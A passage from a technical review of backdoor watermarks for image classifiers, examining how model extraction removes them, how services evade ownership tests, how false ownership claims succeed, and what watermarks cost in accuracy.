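Somebody with half a million suitable pictures and a graphics processor could perhaps train a model honestly instead of stealing one. Guo and Potkonjak made this argument in an earlier paper, and Shafieinejad and colleagues replied that it ignores the work of preparing data. They cited a 2016 industry survey in which data scientists spent about 80% of their time preparing and managing data. A thief doesn't have to label the pictures, because the marked model supplies the labels. Avoiding that work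 is a much stronger motive for theft than saving the $33 of computing time.

The strength of the motive to steal a model depends on the task. Lukas and colleagues cite research in which a network pre-trained on up to 300 million pictures learned to classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes from as few as ten labelled examples each. They take this as a sign that thieves will need less data, but it also weakens the motive to steal. Labelling 10,000 everyday photographs is a modest job, and a developer who does it owes nobody anything. Theft makes more sense when labelling requires scarce experts, as with medical scans.

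The thief in the main experiments also had an unusual advantage, because it queried the model with the owner's own training images. The model would label nearly all of them correctly, and correct labels carry no trace of a watermark. *ChainMarks* (2025) tests the abstract-image, added-content, noise and unrelated-image watermarks alongside a new design. It also assumes that the thief has the owner's training set, and that the thief knows the model's architecture.

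In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues had already tested a thief in a weaker position. They split the training pictures in half between the owner and the thief, with no overlap, and the thief needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries. The copies lost at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Before the attack, the marked models had watermark success rates of nearly 100%.

| Trigger | Success on MNIST copy | Success on CIFAR-10 copy | Time to train marked CIFAR-10 model | Time to extract CIFAR-10 copy |
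|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text | 9.6% | 8.1% | 166 minutes | 244 minutes |
| Noise | 8.5% | 3.4% | 178 minutes | 208 minutes |
| Abstract images | 8.6% | 20% | 112 minutes | 158 minutes |

Most of these rates are no higher than the 10% expected from random guessing, so those watermarks disappeared even without shared training data. The exception is the 20% for abstract images on CIFAR-10. Shafieinejad and colleagues say their attack fully removes watermarks, but a model guessing at random would match at least 20 of 100 triggers only about twice in a thousand tests. The rate is also above the roughly 15% threshold that Lukas and colleagues later set for this design on CIFAR-10.

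Shafieinejad and colleagues present their results as refuting the security claims of Adi and colleagues. Adi and colleagues' theorem covers only thieves who work much faster than ordinary training, and each CIFAR-10 extraction took longer than training the marked model, so the extraction results do not contradict it. Shafieinejad and colleagues' attack on stolen weights is a more serious challenge. It produced models as accurate as the extracted copies in 20 to 33 minutes, which suggests that these backdoors lacked the persistency that the theorem assumes.

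The two studies agree closely, but they share two researchers, Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum. Lee and colleagues worked separately.

### A thief with mismatched pictures

Lee and colleagues applied their 11 watermarks to five datasets, producing 55 marked models. Their thief queried each model with half of the test pictures, plus pictures from another collection, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 model. As in the study by Lukas and colleagues, an attack counted only if it lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points.

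Plain extraction brought the watermark success rate below 80% in 26 of the 55 models, and below 10% in 16. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rate fell below 80%, but a rate well below that can still be strong evidence of copying. The count of 16 is therefore a better guide to how often extraction removed the watermark.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, no extraction attack met the accuracy requirement. The study's totals count the watermarks tested on these datasets as robust, but the results mostly show that the attacker had poor data for a task with 100 or 200 classes.

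Unrelated-image triggers did surprisingly well, with copies returning the planted label for 95% of them on CIFAR-10 and for all or nearly all of them on MNIST and a collection of traffic signs. Lukas and colleagues had found that extraction removed the same design. The thief's pictures probably explain the difference, since they came from outside the task and so were closer to the triggers. Some of the matches may also be due to the triggers sharing one label, as with the house-number triggers of Ngo and colleagues.

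Lee and colleagues also simulated a stronger attack, in which a thief who knew the type of trigger made imitations and used them to teach the copy different answers. This cut the success rate of the unrelated-image triggers on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 9%. However, making the imitations required the stolen model's weights, so a thief with only black-box access could not have used this method.

Each of the 11 watermarks failed against at least two attacks that needed no knowledge of its design. Lee and colleagues advise owners to give all the triggers the same label and to choose them from the same kind of images as the training data.

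### Suspect services that dodge the test

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and interfere with the ownership test. In *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018), Hitaj and Mancini proposed two ways to do this and tried them on watermarks like those of Adi and colleagues.

In the first attack, the thief steals several models that do the same job and returns whichever answer gets the most votes. Each model has a different owner and different triggers, so when one gives a planted answer, the others usually outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini tested this with seven digit classifiers, each trained on ten triggers. On average, an owner recovered at most 25.5% of the planted labels. With three classifiers, the average was 34%.

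They concluded that the owner could no longer prove ownership. That conclusion is reasonable with only ten triggers, but with 100, the same 25% would be strong statistical evidence. On ImageNet, Hitaj and Mancini reported a recovered share of about 15% for seven models, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

The second method needs only one stolen model. The thief trains a small detector to spot inputs that look like triggers. The service gives random answers to those inputs, because refusing to answer might arouse suspicion. The detectors correctly classified between 93% and 96% of pictures as either ordinary photographs or abstract and computer-made images. This method is more damaging than voting because the owner's success rate falls close to chance and extra triggers of the same kind do not help much.

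Lee and colleagues later tested detectors on all 55 of their watermarked models. For 38 of them, the detector correctly told triggers from ordinary pictures at least 85% of the time on an equal mix of the two. The one design that mostly escaped detection took its triggers from the same kind of pictures as the training data, which is one reason for their advice to owners.

### Newer designs under outside tests

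Two recent studies each ran the same attacks on multiple watermarks designed to survive extraction. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested DAWN, the entangled watermark, MEA-Defender and an older backdoor made from combined images. They used ten extraction methods to copy watermarked CIFAR-10 models, querying the models with Tiny-ImageNet images. The success rates count only triggers that unwatermarked models answer differently.

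| Watermark | Plain extraction | Labels only | Lowest of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 49.1% | 49.4% | 6.5% |
| Entangled | 39.9% | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| Combined pictures | 43.8% | 26.4% | 10.8% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 47.8% | 36.6% |

The copies in the first column were 83% to 89% accurate, so these watermarks do carry over to useful copies, unlike most ordinary triggers. This supports the designers' main claim. But MEA-Defender's rate is well below the 84% to 98% that Lv and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, as it was in the rerun by Mei and colleagues.

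The lowest rates confirm the earlier finding that a watermark can survive plain extraction but fail against a thief who adapts. The most damaging attack on both DAWN and the entangled watermark was the answer-averaging attack that Lukas and colleagues had devised against DAWN.

Xu and colleagues also overstate their case when they argue from information theory that a watermark cannot pass reliably through labels alone. They reason that the labels for the ordinary task use up all the information that the answers can carry, but in their own results MEA-Defender reached 40.8% with labels only, and Mei and colleagues later reported 97.6% for T2S.

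Low rates make a claim more laborious. Xu and colleagues estimate the number of test queries as

$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the watermark success rate and the two $Z$ values depend on how often the owner will tolerate a false accusation or a missed copy. If those limits are one in 10,000 and one in 100, a rate of 10% requires 7,730 queries, and halving the rate quadruples the number. The formula overstates the burden at least fourfold, because it assumes more random variation than a yes-or-no result can have. Even so, an owner facing a rate of 2% would need thousands of queries, and a suspicious service might notice them.

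The second study, *Class-feature Watermark*, looks at what a thief can do after extraction, when they hold the copy's weights and can attack them as if they were stolen. It tested the entangled watermark, MEA-Defender, the margin-based watermark and a simple blended-picture backdoor on CIFAR-10, with 25,000 queries for each extraction. The entangled watermark and MEA-Defender transferred strongly to the copies, and the other two transferred less well.

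Eight existing removal methods failed to clear all of these watermarks. The researchers argue that a trigger is hard to erase without harming the main task when it shares internal features with ordinary pictures. To measure this sharing, they compare the network's internal responses to triggers and to ordinary pictures at every layer, and take the lowest similarity. In their view, extraction will not pass the watermark on if the responses are unrelated in even one layer. If they are right, shared features both help a watermark carry over to a copy and make it harder to remove from that copy.

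The researchers then designed a removal method for such watermarks, which needed only 5% of the ordinary data. It cut the success rates of the older designs by at least 88.79%, to below the level of unmarked models. In one test on an original marked model, it cut the entangled watermark's success rate by 91.25% and lowered accuracy by 0.54 points. A watermark that survives extraction may therefore still be removed, because a thief can combine extraction with a later attack, much as Lukas and colleagues combined transfer learning with a second technique.

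The margin-based watermark's weak transfer may partly reflect a poor reproduction. The version in this test was only 73.77% accurate, compared with the 87.81% that Kim and colleagues reported.

Both research teams also presented their own watermarks, and each found that its own did best. The *Class-feature* watermark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% after extraction followed by the new removal method, but its designers built it specifically to resist that method. Neither study tested DeepTracer, ComMark or T2S.

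## How often an innocent model is accused

A high watermark success rate is evidence of copying only if unmarked models rarely reach it. When an owner assigns labels to the triggers at random, the chance that an unmarked model will pass the test can be calculated. For some other kinds of trigger, the measured rate for unmarked models is far higher, and a dishonest accuser can deliberately raise it.

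### Matches by chance

Suppose an owner sends $N$ triggers to an unmarked model, which has a chance $p$ of giving the planted label for each one, independently of the others. The chance that it matches at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

With 100 triggers and ten possible labels, $p$ is 0.1 and the model matches 10 triggers on average. Higher counts quickly become unlikely:

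| Matches out of 100 | Chance for an unmarked model |
|---|---|
| 15 or more | 7.3%, or about 1 in 14 |
| 20 or more | 0.2%, or about 1 in 500 |
| 30 or more | 0.0000024%, or about 1 in 41 million |

A result of 15 is therefore weak evidence, while 30 would be overwhelming if the assumptions held.

Chance matches are even rarer when a task has more classes. Szyller and colleagues applied the same formula in *DAWN* (2019), the paper on falsifying some of an API's answers, to a model with 256 classes and 70 triggers. An unmarked model would match a fifth of those triggers with a probability below $2^{-64}$, so the owner could tolerate wrong answers on the other four fifths.

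### How many triggers an owner needs

An owner can also start from an acceptable risk and work out the size of the trigger set. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of triggers that a copy may get wrong and $L$ the number of labels. To pass, a model has to match a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, while an unmarked model is expected to match only $1/L$. It would have to beat its expected result by a margin of

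$$t = 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{L}$$

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits the chance of this to $e^{-2Nt^2}$. If the owner wants the chance to be at most $2^{-n}$, then $2Nt^2$ must be at least $n \ln 2$, which gives

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{n \ln 2}{2\left(1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{L}\right)^2}$$

Adi and colleagues use the same inequality for this purpose, but the formula printed in their paper has a negative denominator, so any number of triggers would satisfy it.

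The required number depends heavily on the threshold. For ten labels and a risk of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, the formula gives:

| Share of triggers a copy must match | Tolerated error $\varepsilon$ | Triggers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 87 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1,387 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper bound on the risk of accusing an innocent model, especially at low thresholds. For 100 triggers and a 20% threshold, the bound is 13.5%, but the exact risk is 0.2%. An owner who used the exact formula for the last row of the table would need fewer than 600 triggers.

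### Weak watermarks and repeated tests

Extraction often leaves a weak watermark, so the owner has to lower the threshold or send more queries. The entangled watermark's lowest average success rate on extracted copies was 18.74%, and Jia and colleagues say that at this rate the owner needs just under 100 queries for 95% confidence.

By the binomial formula, an owner using such a test with 100 triggers has to require at least 16 matches to keep the risk of a false positive below 5%. The owner would then miss about one in five copies that match 18.74% of triggers on average.

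A 5% risk may also be too high. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models, ten of which are copies. At a 5% error rate, the test will wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 innocent models. Even if it catches all ten copies, five out of six flagged models will be innocent.

To keep the chance of any false accusation in the batch below 5%, the owner needs a false accusation rate of at most 1 in 20,000 per model. With 100 triggers, the owner must require at least 24 matches, which the weakly marked copy would reach only about 11% of the time. Catching that copy 95% of the time at the same false accusation rate would take roughly 470 triggers.

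The same problem arises if an owner tests one suspect model with many trigger sets and reports only the one that worked. *MeMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, warns that registering many keys raises the chance that one of them later matches someone else's model. A court would need to know how many trigger sets the owner registered and how many models the owner tested.

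The figure of 50 false accusations is an average, and some trigger sets might produce none. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so if one unmarked model passes a trigger set by accident, hundreds of others may well pass it too.

### What unmarked models do with real triggers

To measure how unmarked models respond to triggers, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 trigger sets of 100 triggers each for every watermark design. They tested these on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 publicly available ImageNet models of various architectures. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and set the threshold at the success rate that 5% of unmarked models should exceed.

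| Triggers | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random guessing | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abstract images with random labels | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| DAWN | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Unrelated images | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Added content | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Entangled | 5.2% | 16.4% |

Abstract images with random labels behave almost exactly as the calculation predicts, and the models needn't guess at random for this to happen. An unmarked model might classify every abstract image as a bird, but it would match only the triggers that happened to be labelled "bird", about 10 in 100. The randomness comes from the owner's draw of the labels, so the binomial formula holds however the model behaves, as long as the owner drew them independently of the model.

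That protection disappears when all the triggers share one label, as in Ngo and colleagues' house-number tests. The triggers are then closer to a single piece of evidence than to 100 separate ones, because an unmarked model may put them all in the planted class. This doesn't always happen. The unrelated images, which were handwritten characters, also shared a label, and their results were still close to random guessing. But the result then depends on which class an unmarked model tends to choose for the triggers. Giving all triggers the same label, as Lee and colleagues advise, helps a watermark survive but can also make a false accusation more likely.

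In the CIFAR-10 tests, the threshold for noise triggers varied with the noise settings and reached 48.7%. Every trigger picture carried the same heavy speckle, which interferes with an unmarked model in much the same way each time and may lead it to give much the same answer. The pictures were of cats and the planted label was "dog", and the noise probably hid the details that separate the two. The resemblance between the animals cannot fully explain the high threshold, because the added-content triggers used the same pair and had a threshold of only 7.2%.

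Resemblance seems to explain the entangled watermark's result on ImageNet. The method uses two classes that the model already represents in similar ways, since these are easier to entangle. On ImageNet these were tiger sharks and hammerhead sharks, which an ordinary classifier may confuse even without a watermark. The threshold was more than 25 times what random guessing would require. On CIFAR-10, where the classes were deer and frogs, the threshold was lower than random guessing would require. Jia and colleagues had warned against triggers that look like the planted class, but their method for helping the watermark survive extraction can make an owner more likely to choose such triggers.

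Some designs also depend on whether a trigger affects different models in the same way. Frontier Stitching, which Lukas and colleagues also tested, uses adversarial examples. The owner trains the marked model to label them correctly and expects them to mislead unmarked models. However, half of the pictures did not mislead even the original model, and unmarked models are likely to label those correctly too. The thresholds were therefore high, at 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues add that a developer can raise an unmarked model's success rate by training it to resist adversarial examples. This is an ordinary security measure, so an honest developer who takes it could look more like a thief.

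The bell curve fits poorly when matches are very rare. On ImageNet, the threshold for abstract images is 0.7%, so a single match out of 100 exceeds it. A model guessing at random would get at least one match 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended error rate.

Testing 30 unmarked models is not enough to establish that false positives are rare. Even if none of them produces a false positive, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing directly that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unmarked models with no false positives. Tests on unmarked models can expose a bad trigger set, but the tiny probabilities that owners often quote have to be calculated with the binomial formula, using trigger labels chosen at random.

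Owners still use that formula where its assumptions are doubtful. For *DeepTracer*, whose triggers combine pictures from four classes, Yang and colleagues consider 2,000 samples, ten classes and a threshold of 20%. If each sample had an independent 10% chance of matching, an innocent model would pass with a probability of around $10^{-40}$. But the results are not independent, because all the composites share a planted label and a layout. Yang and colleagues also discarded composites that already worked on an unmarked model, and precautions like this are better grounds for confidence than the calculated probability.

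An owner can't safely borrow a threshold from another design either. *LineageMark* (2026) compared two watermarks that are read from a model's weights, using a threshold of 75% for both. The test wrongly accepted 176 of 200 invalid keys for the older scheme and one of 200 for the paper's own. Trigger-based watermarks work differently but have the same problem, because a success rate can't be interpreted until somebody has measured how unmarked models or wrong keys score.

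### Deliberate false claims

The discussion so far assumes an honest accuser. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a dishonest accuser could cause an independent model to be identified as stolen. Two of the researchers, Szyller and Asokan, had helped design DAWN.

The argument relies on the fact that adversarial examples often transfer. A picture altered to mislead one classifier will often mislead another that somebody else trained for the same task, even if the two have different architectures and training data. An accuser can therefore use their own model to make misleading pictures and register them as a trigger set. When a competitor later releases an independent model, it will often make the same mistakes, which the accuser can present as evidence of a watermark. The accuser needs no access to the competitor's model, which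 may not exist when they register the triggers.

Adi and colleagues' proof against keys prepared in advance has a gap. It relies on the assumption that an accurate model gives most meaningful pictures their true labels. That is true of ordinary pictures, but a model can be very accurate on those and still mislabel nearly every picture in a set chosen to cause errors.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership tests and tried false claims against six, including three backdoor watermarks. They considered three ways for a judge to set the threshold. The most lenient uses the highest success rate found among unmarked models, the strictest uses the lowest found among stolen copies, and the middle option averages the rates of both groups. Each accuser registered 100 triggers. The table shows the results when the accuser's model and the innocent model had different architectures and training data,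 which was usually the hardest case for the accuser. The ImageNet task used only ten of the classes.

| Watermark and task | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold | Success rate of false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN, CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
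| Abstract images, ImageNet | 15.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Entangled, ImageNet | 12.0% | 37.5% | 63.0% | 87.6% |
| DAWN, ImageNet | 3.0% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 87.6% |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible for real use, and all but one in the table passed even the strictest. They write that only a different scheme withstood false claims at the strictest threshold, but their own figures show that DAWN also did so on CIFAR-10 in this setting.

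Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces, was also tested. Its architecture and training data were unknown to the testers, yet it matched about 68% of the triggers for each of the three watermarks, enough to pass at every threshold. The task had only two possible answers, so any mistake by the service counted as a match.

An accuser can make a false claim using a model less accurate than the one they accuse. On CIFAR-10, accusers whose model was 75% accurate could exceed the middle thresholds against an innocent model that was 86.3% accurate. But they need training data similar to the innocent developer's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

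The thresholds in the table probably make false claims look harder to win than they would be in a dispute over extraction. Liu and colleagues set the strictest threshold using "extracted" copies they made by fine-tuning the original weights on the original model's answers. A copy trained from random weights usually keeps less of the watermark. A judge who wants to catch such copies has to accept a lower success rate, which makes it easier for a dishonest accuser to win.

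### When models share a foundation

False claims may be even easier when developers build on the same public model. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied soft prompts for CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. A soft prompt is a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to a task. It is typically less than 0.1% of CLIP's size, so two independently developed products can be almost identical.

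They define a false claim formally. Let $V_o$ be the accuser's prompt, $V_I$ an independent one, $\mathcal{M}$ the shared model and $g(x)$ the true label of picture $x$. The claim succeeds if, for every registered picture,

$$\mathcal{M}(V_o, x) = \mathcal{M}(V_I, x) \ne g(x)$$

The two products give the same wrong answer. An honest owner's triggers have the same effect on a stolen copy, so the answers alone aren't enough to tell theft from a false claim. The definition is stricter than most real tests, which allow some mismatches.

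Yang, Sun and colleagues used unmodified CLIP to make misleading pictures. Two independently adapted versions of CLIP also misclassified these pictures at high rates, usually as the same wrong class. In another test, they trained two prompts on separate samples from one picture collection. Three existing methods, which compare natural traits instead of planted behaviour, all wrongly identified one prompt as a copy of the other. One of these methods gave error probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for its false conclusions.

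*FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found that existing fingerprints based on a model's natural traits are open to false ownership claims. It proposes choosing a specific target for the fingerprint in advance.

### Claims made after seeing the model

An accuser who can examine an innocent model first can more easily make it appear to match. *MeMark* calls this a fitted claim. In its test, the accuser left the model unchanged and chose a key to suit it. The model's outputs at first matched 16 of the key's 32 bits, as expected by chance. They matched all 32 once the accuser selected outputs that the model already tended to produce.

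A developer accused of copying can use the same trick to cast doubt on a genuine claim. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, studied watermarks in public datasets, which pass a backdoor to any model trained on the data. Once accused, the developer creates a second trigger that looks different but produces the same behaviour, and presents it as a rival watermark. Across six watermarking methods, the forgeries were at least as statistically convincing as the originals.

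Li and colleagues also prove that any test based only on a model's responses is vulnerable to such false accusations. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, because two triggers that produce the same responses must produce the same test result. It doesn't show that anyone can find the second trigger, but their experiments suggest that this is often possible.

### Commitments, judges and keys

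The standard answer to claims made after the fact is a time-stamped commitment, which fixes the triggers without revealing them. Under *DAWN*'s rules, the owner registers the model first and then each trigger set, and can claim only models registered later or not at all. If two parties dispute ownership, the model registered earlier counts as the original. A developer can therefore defeat some false claims by registering a model before releasing it.

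The rules work only if people follow them, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamped registration. Li and colleagues say dataset owners rarely use time-stamps either, because of cost and complexity. Time-stamps also don't protect an innocent model from misleading pictures that the accuser registered before the model existed.

A judge can catch many false accusations by training several independent models and running the accuser's triggers on them. Triggers that work on every model in the field will also work on the judge's models, so the judge can reject the claim. The same test would expose an honest owner's badly chosen triggers. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser could file repeated claims to learn about the judge's models and then design triggers that avoid them, so they suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

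The two safeguards depend on each other. Without a time-stamp, an accuser can tailor triggers to one suspect model and make sure they fail on others, so testing them on the judge's independent models would not expose the false accusation. A time-stamp alone does not stop an accuser who prepared false triggers in advance. Using both safeguards is expensive, since a judge may have to train several models as capable as the one in dispute.

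Innocent developers could also protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the false claim's success rate fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the middle threshold of 29% for abstract images. The defence lowered the innocent model's accuracy by about three percentage points and can make training 3 to 30 times longer.

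Preventing the accuser from choosing the triggers would address the cause of false accusations more directly. The judge could generate the triggers instead, but owners would then have to contact the judge before releasing each model, even if no dispute ever arose. A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the embedding procedure would not be enough, because it would not show how the owner picked the trigger images.

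A secret key can replace the judge if a fixed public procedure turns the key into triggers. *DAWN* does this for the labels by computing each false answer from the input and a key. But accusers can still choose the inputs. Liu and colleagues altered pictures until other models gave the labels the key required, and more than 88% of the altered pictures still passed DAWN's consistency check.

The procedure therefore has to generate both the inputs and the labels. A dishonest accuser could then only try one key after another and register the one with the most matches. With a threshold of 30 matches out of 100, one key in 41 million would pass by chance on a given model with ten classes. Raising the threshold to 50 lowers that chance to about $6 \times 10^{-24}$, so even a trillion attempts would almost certainly fail.

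Few extracted copies with ordinary triggers would reach 50 matches, though. Key-generated triggers did not carry over to extracted copies in the October 2026 experiments on hyperdimensional classifiers. Kim and colleagues' margin-based watermark comes closer to meeting both needs. Its triggers are ordinary pictures with random wrong labels, and extracted copies matched more than half of them in the designers' own tests. In principle, a key could select those pictures from a fixed public collection and assign their labels, leaving the accuser little to manipulate.

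## What the watermark costs the marked model

A watermark can survive extraction but harm the marked model too much to be practical. Kim and colleagues' margin-based model, for example, was about five percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the model they marked in the usual way. Owners also have to consider how many triggers a model can hold and whether someone else could use them to make it fail.

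### Lost accuracy

Lukas and colleagues found that almost all of the eleven watermarks they tested lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The exception was DeepSigns, a white-box design that stores its mark in a network's internal signals, which lowered accuracy by more than three points on ImageNet. DAWN also gives honest users some of its deliberately wrong answers.

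Losing one percentage point of accuracy matters more for a model that is already accurate. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, trained an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.6% accurate, so it misclassified 5.4% of pictures. Losing one point would increase its errors by nearly a fifth.

For the entangled watermark, Jia and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.81 points over six tasks. Most of that comes from the ResNet-18 trained on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 3.3 points, while the other five networks lost about 0.3 on average. These losses are relative to networks with an ordinary watermark, so they leave out any accuracy lost to the ordinary watermark itself. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, both kinds of marked network became much less accurate than an unmarked one as the number of classes grew.

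Jia and colleagues also trained many networks with different settings to see how accuracy varied with the strength of the watermark. On Fashion-MNIST, settings that made the watermark more likely to survive extraction generally made the network less accurate. Two settings had a clear effect:

- **The weight on entanglement, $\kappa$.** At a value of around 10, the network was about as accurate as an unmarked one and the watermark success rate was about 40%. Larger values pushed the success rate towards 100%, but accuracy fell sharply.
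- **The ratio of ordinary data to triggers.** Above 3, extraction could remove the watermark. Below 1, accuracy dropped significantly.

On Speech Commands, many settings left almost no watermark, but a few gave a strong one with little loss of accuracy. An owner may therefore have to train many networks to find good settings.

Choosing two similar classes for the trigger and the planted label strengthened the watermark on Fashion-MNIST without reducing accuracy. But similar classes can make false positives more likely, as happened with two species of shark on ImageNet.

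### Why shared features cost more

Hu and colleagues compared several watermarks on the same network designs. The table shows the drop in accuracy from each watermark, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs of objects. The last column shows the share of 20 distilled CIFAR-10 copies that the ownership test identified, at a threshold that 5% of unmarked models would pass. The thief had a fifth of the training data.

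| Watermark | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on Caltech-101 | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 0.5 | 1.0 | None | 20% |
| Added content | 0.4 | 1.0 | None | 10% |
| Entangled | 3.1 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 80% |
| MEA-Defender | 17.7 | 15.7 | Not tested | 100% |
| Class-feature | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 100% |

The two ordinary watermarks reduced the marked model's accuracy only slightly, but they rarely transferred to extracted copies. The other three, which share features with the main task, reduced accuracy more but transferred much better. Jia and colleagues point out that an ordinary watermark is lost during extraction because its triggers are separate from the main task, and that this same separation protects the network's accuracy.

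Hu and colleagues explain the cost with a limit on how much information a label can carry. Let $\hat Y$ be the model's answer, $Y_{sem}$ the true class, $Y_w$ a planted label chosen independently of it, and $C$ the number of classes. Then

$$I(\hat Y; Y_w \mid Y_{sem}) \;\le\; \log C - I(\hat Y; Y_{sem})$$

The left side is how much the model's answer reveals about the planted label to someone who already knows the true class. The right side is the most information a label can carry, minus how much the answer reveals about the true class. With ten equally common classes, a label carries at most 3.32 bits, and a model that is always right uses all of them to identify the true class.

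This proves that a model cannot give the same picture both its true label and a different planted label, but it does not explain large losses on other pictures. If an owner used 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures as triggers, getting every trigger wrong would affect only 0.5% of the training set.

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the rest of the loss comes from generalisation. They took 250 pictures from one class, rotated them, and used them as triggers. When all the triggers had the same wrong label, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%. One class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, so misclassifying almost the whole class would cause a loss of about these 11.3 points. When each trigger had its own random label, there was no general rule to learn, and the loss was only 2.3 points.

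The same generalisation seems to carry the watermark into a copy. Distilled copies gave the planted label for 46.5% of the triggers that shared one label, but for only 13.1% of those with random labels. Unmarked models did so for 9.2%.

*T2S* passed its watermark to CIFAR-10 copies through labels alone and lowered the marked model's accuracy by only half a point. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an owner who relies on labels alone cannot have both high accuracy and a robust watermark. The class-feature watermark in the table also caused a fairly small drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

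Their alternative, TOPMark, leaves the top answer unchanged and puts the watermark in the scores of the other classes. A secret key divides those classes into two groups, and for each trigger the owner trains the model to give one group a higher average score. TOPMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets, and the test identified every distilled copy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, the test works only if the suspect service returns scores, so a thief can avoid it by returning only labels.

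### How many triggers a classifier can hold

An owner may need many triggers for repeated ownership disputes, or to detect a weak watermark in an extracted copy. Many triggers also let the owner mark each customer's copy differently, and so identify who leaked a model. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) does this with ten triggers, each standing for one bit. The owner reads a bit as present if its trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold. In the classification test, the triggers were rectangles of noise at ten fixed positions, and the owner read every bit correctly. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 customers. However, if all the combinations are in use, a thief who removes one trigger turns the mark into another customer's, and the owner would accuse the wrong customer. Leaving some combinations unused would reduce that risk.

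Classifiers can learn a useful number of triggers with little loss of accuracy. *ROSE* (2022) tested 40, 64 and 128 triggers. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points with 40 triggers and by 0.24 with 128. On CIFAR-10, it never fell by more than 0.66 points. The largest drop in any test was 0.9 points, for a network adapted from another task.

*Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) increased the number of triggers from 50 to 1,000. The networks could still recall their triggers accurately, so the damage to ordinary accuracy was what limited capacity. That damage varied between tasks and was greater on MNIST and Caltech-101, so an easy task like MNIST does not necessarily leave more room for triggers.

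In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks with up to 1,024 triggers of several types. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost. The ImageNet task used 100 of the dataset's classes.

| Trigger type | CIFAR-10: 64 triggers | 256 | 1,024 | ImageNet: 64 triggers | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
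| Unrelated images | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stamped patch | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Black border | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

The type of trigger mattered more than the number. Using sixteen times as many noise triggers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only another 0.2 points. A lack of capacity can't explain the largest drops in accuracy, because they shrank when the networks had more triggers to learn. They may come from variation between training runs, so an owner who sees a large drop could try retraining before reducing the number of triggers.

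### A fault that others can use

A backdoor watermark can make a network less safe even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. Shao and colleagues object that the watermark is a real fault, because an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it to produce a chosen wrong answer. For example, if a hospital's scan classifier answers "healthy" whenever a small mark appears in the corner, anyone who knows the mark can use it to hide a disease.

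The danger depends on the trigger. Someone who learns a fixed set of 100 abstract images can cause errors only on pictures that nobody would normally submit, but someone who learns a stamped pattern can cause errors on almost any picture of the right kind. An owner who reveals the pattern in public during an ownership dispute exposes every customer still using the model to this attack.

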